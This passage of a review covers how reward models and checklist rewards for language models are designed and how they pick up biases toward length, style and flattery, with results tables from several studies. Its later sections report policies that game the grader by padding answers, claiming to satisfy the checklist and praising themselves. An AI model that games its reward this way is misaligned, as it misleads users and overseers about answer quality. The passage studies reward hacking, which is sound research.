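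The weights alone probably didn't cause the fall, because DPO on the same weighted score left TruthfulQA unchanged. The comparison is confounded, though, because the second round of DPO used different prompts and started from a model that had already improved on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also report no results with other weights, so their experiments don't show how the balance between correctness and coherence affects the assistant.

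### Removing length from the reward

A weighted sum helps only if the separate ratings are themselves free of style bias. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that tries to remove one such bias from ordinary preference labels. The model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum has to predict which answer annotators chose. Training also minimises

|correlation(quality output, token count)| − correlation(length output, token count)

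The lowest possible value is −1, when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output correlates perfectly with it. Another term penalises overlap between the internal features that the two outputs rely on. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy only on the quality output.

The researchers used about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, where people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The correlation between the rankings by reward and by length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the reward model made different mistakes:

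| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| Two outputs, correlation term only | 83.3% | 44.8% | 70.1% |
| Two outputs, both terms | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

The full version made 6.1 fewer mistakes per 100 pairs when people preferred the shorter answer, and 4.4 more when they preferred the longer one. Even without a correlation with length, the full version chose the shorter answer less than half the time when people preferred it. Those pairs may be harder, or their longer answers may have had other features that the model learned to reward.

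The policies improved more clearly. Eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts and preferred the policies trained on the quality output to those trained on an ordinary reward with a penalty for each token. The researchers matched the policies for average length, so the students weren't just choosing the shorter answers. Increasing the KL penalty also kept answers short, but it kept the policy closer to the starting model, which made the policy less successful.

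Length is an easy feature to remove because a program can count tokens. A developer could probably treat bold text or bullet points the same way, but removing flattery would first require a reliable measure of tone. The researchers left other features to future work.

### Training on pairs that differ only in style

Developers can also change the training data instead of the reward model. They write the same content in two styles, for example with and without bullet points, and label the pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

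−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The loss is smallest, at 0.693, when d, the difference between the two versions' rewards, is zero. It rises to 0.813 when either version's reward is higher by 1, so training pushes the two rewards closer together.

A few such pairs may be enough. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model developed a strong preference for bold text when biased pairs made up less than 1% of its training data, and a similar number of pairs might remove such a preference. But ordinary training data contain many pairs that support the existing preference, so removing it would probably take more.

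Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested a related method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They trained their reward models further on synthetic pairs that contrasted answers with and without an exaggerated feature, such as length or jargon. The average gap between how often the models favoured a feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. But the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The training therefore did more to correct the models' average preference than to help them predict when people would like a feature.

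If the plain version always wins, the reward model may learn to favour plain answers even when a list would help. Labelling the pair a tie is right only if the two versions are equally useful, which someone has to check.

### Checklists marked by a language model

Many recent methods collect no human ratings of the answers. Instead, one language model writes a checklist for each prompt, and another decides which items an answer satisfies. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers using rewards based on these checklists for tasks that can't be checked automatically, and alongside automatic checks for tasks that can.

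Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write checklists for medical and scientific questions, based on reference answers. Each item belongs to one of four categories:

| Category | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Critical facts and safety checks |
| Important | 0.7 | Key reasoning, completeness and, for medicine, clarity |
| Optional | 0.3 | Helpful style, extra depth, conciseness |
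| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoiding common mistakes |

The reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Gunjal and colleagues wanted factual correctness to outweigh style, but a weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. An invented checklist for the earlier question about when the clocks change in Britain could have four items: the right direction (Essential), the right date and hour (Important), clarity (Important) and conciseness (Optional). The weights add up to 2.7.

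The rough answer gets both facts right. If the grader fails it on clarity for its spelling and on conciseness for its repetition, it earns 1.7 out of 2.7, or 0.63. The polished answer gets the direction wrong but meets every other criterion, so it also earns 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7. Under the instructions for writing medical checklists, an answer missing an Essential item is invalid, but when the scores are summed, such an answer loses only one point.

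Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole checklist and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions graded against physicians' criteria, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than models trained on scores given without a checklist. The categories made little difference. In a separate test, models scored 37.2% with categories in the checklists and 38.8% without them. Using only the Essential items gave 34.9%, so the less critical items helped, though this doesn't show whether those about style contributed.

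In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model examine answers of varying quality, list the ways they could fail, and give each resulting checklist item a weight from 0 to 100. Presentation can get a lot of the weight. For a question about how dyspraxia affects the command of fire crews, the checklist had five items, none of them about whether the claims were true. Two were about coverage, with weights of 100 and 80. The other three, logical flow (90), freedom from irrelevant information (75) and conciseness (75), made up 57% of the total weight.

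Early in the project, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added an item with the maximum weight of 100 to every checklist. It required the answer to address the request directly, avoid excessive information, and match the tone of the context.

They then compared DPO on checklist scores with DPO on scores from an older Skywork reward model:

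| Benchmark | Starting model | Checklists | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Arena Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

Checklists were better for following detailed instructions, but the reward model did better on general requests, even after the benchmarks controlled for style. Length control removed about half of its lead on AlpacaEval, so part of that lead probably came from longer answers. But its lead on Arena Hard grew from 0.5 to 1.9 points with style control, so length and formatting alone don't explain it.

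### How long answers come back

Checklists mostly reward answers for including things, and a longer answer can include more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify nearly 13,000 checklist items. Items that rewarded something for being present had 90.2% of the weight, including 11.3% for style and communication, while items that penalised errors or other undesirable content had 8.6%.

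They trained a small model on medical checklists, using a fairly accurate grader. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. When they used the checklists, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklists, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
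|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The style items don't seem to be the main reason, because success on them correlated with length at only 0.11, compared with 0.47 for items about including facts. Items about content can therefore make presentation worse. The ratings without checklists also reflect the judges' instructions, because Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard, but judges without it might have penalized the length less.

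Mahmoud and colleagues think the checklists contained too few penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on adding up the items, which lets a policy that gets the one critical decision wrong recover the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers tested this on medical questions by changing how they combined the items. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed checklists, and "appropriateness" is the score on separate physicians' criteria not used in training.

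| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same items in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

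Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped. Grouping items helped more, because a group's weight counts only if the answer satisfies every item in it. In the clock example, putting the two facts in one group and the two presentation items in another would leave the rough answer at 0.63 but lower the polished one to 1.0 out of 2.7, or 0.37. In the last row, each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

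Both explanations are probably partly right. Grouping the same items raised appropriateness, so summing them was one problem. But every trained model still scored well below the untrained one, and answers could still get a higher reward by satisfying more groups. The results also vary by subject. For writing tasks, training on a weighted sum raised the appropriateness score by 16 points.

### Style bias in the grader

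Even a well-designed checklist depends on the model that marks it. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Gunjal and colleagues had used. On the medical questions, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the checklist items that GPT-4o-mini newly credited at the start of training, and this share rose to 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

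Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested biases about presentation directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (certain words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular format). They tried each feature on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. It didn't learn to add good wishes when following general instructions, or to use the format in answers about health, probably because it rarely produced those features there.

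The policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. The model adopted the format more slowly, and even when asked for it directly, produced it correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Simple habits of presentation may therefore be easier to exploit than elaborate layouts. However, the planted bonus was large, and real graders' preferences are likely to be weaker and less consistent.

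Similar problems appear without a planted bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high marks by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the checklist. The researchers searched for typical phrases to find such answers, then had a model regrade them with instructions not to reward the claims alone. The answers' average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the grader wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards did.

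A better grader can't make up for an item missing from the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a checklist that checks only whether an answer names the right capital. An answer that does so can also include a false statement and still get full marks.

### Does separating the ratings penalise clear writing?

Separating presentation from content could make assistants harder to understand, because clarity is often part of what makes an answer useful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on a weighted sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. If a checklist covers only whether the referral is present, an answer would pass even though a worried parent might not finish reading it.

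The objection is strongest against methods that remove a feature from the reward altogether. Like Arena's style control, the two-output reward model doesn't separate useful explanation from padding, so it discourages both. One result is probably its lower accuracy when people preferred the longer answer.

The objection is weaker against a weighted sum, because a developer can rate clarity separately and still reward it. HelpSteer2's weighted score rewards clarity twice, through coherence and helpfulness. A single score doesn't reliably reward clear writing either, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers and jargon much more often than people did. With separate ratings, the developer can at least see when clarity has fallen and increase its weight. For pairs that differ only in style, annotators can choose the clearer version instead of declaring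 a tie.

A good checklist can also define clarity by what the reader needs to do. "Tells the parent when to call a doctor before giving other advice" is easier to mark than "is clear", and an answer can't satisfy it by adding headings. Writing such an item for every prompt is difficult. Failure clauses can partly substitute for these items, although removing them lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much results varied between training runs. The policy trained on groups with failure clauses met both of the physicians' criteria for the fever message, but its answer was still about 5,300 characters long.
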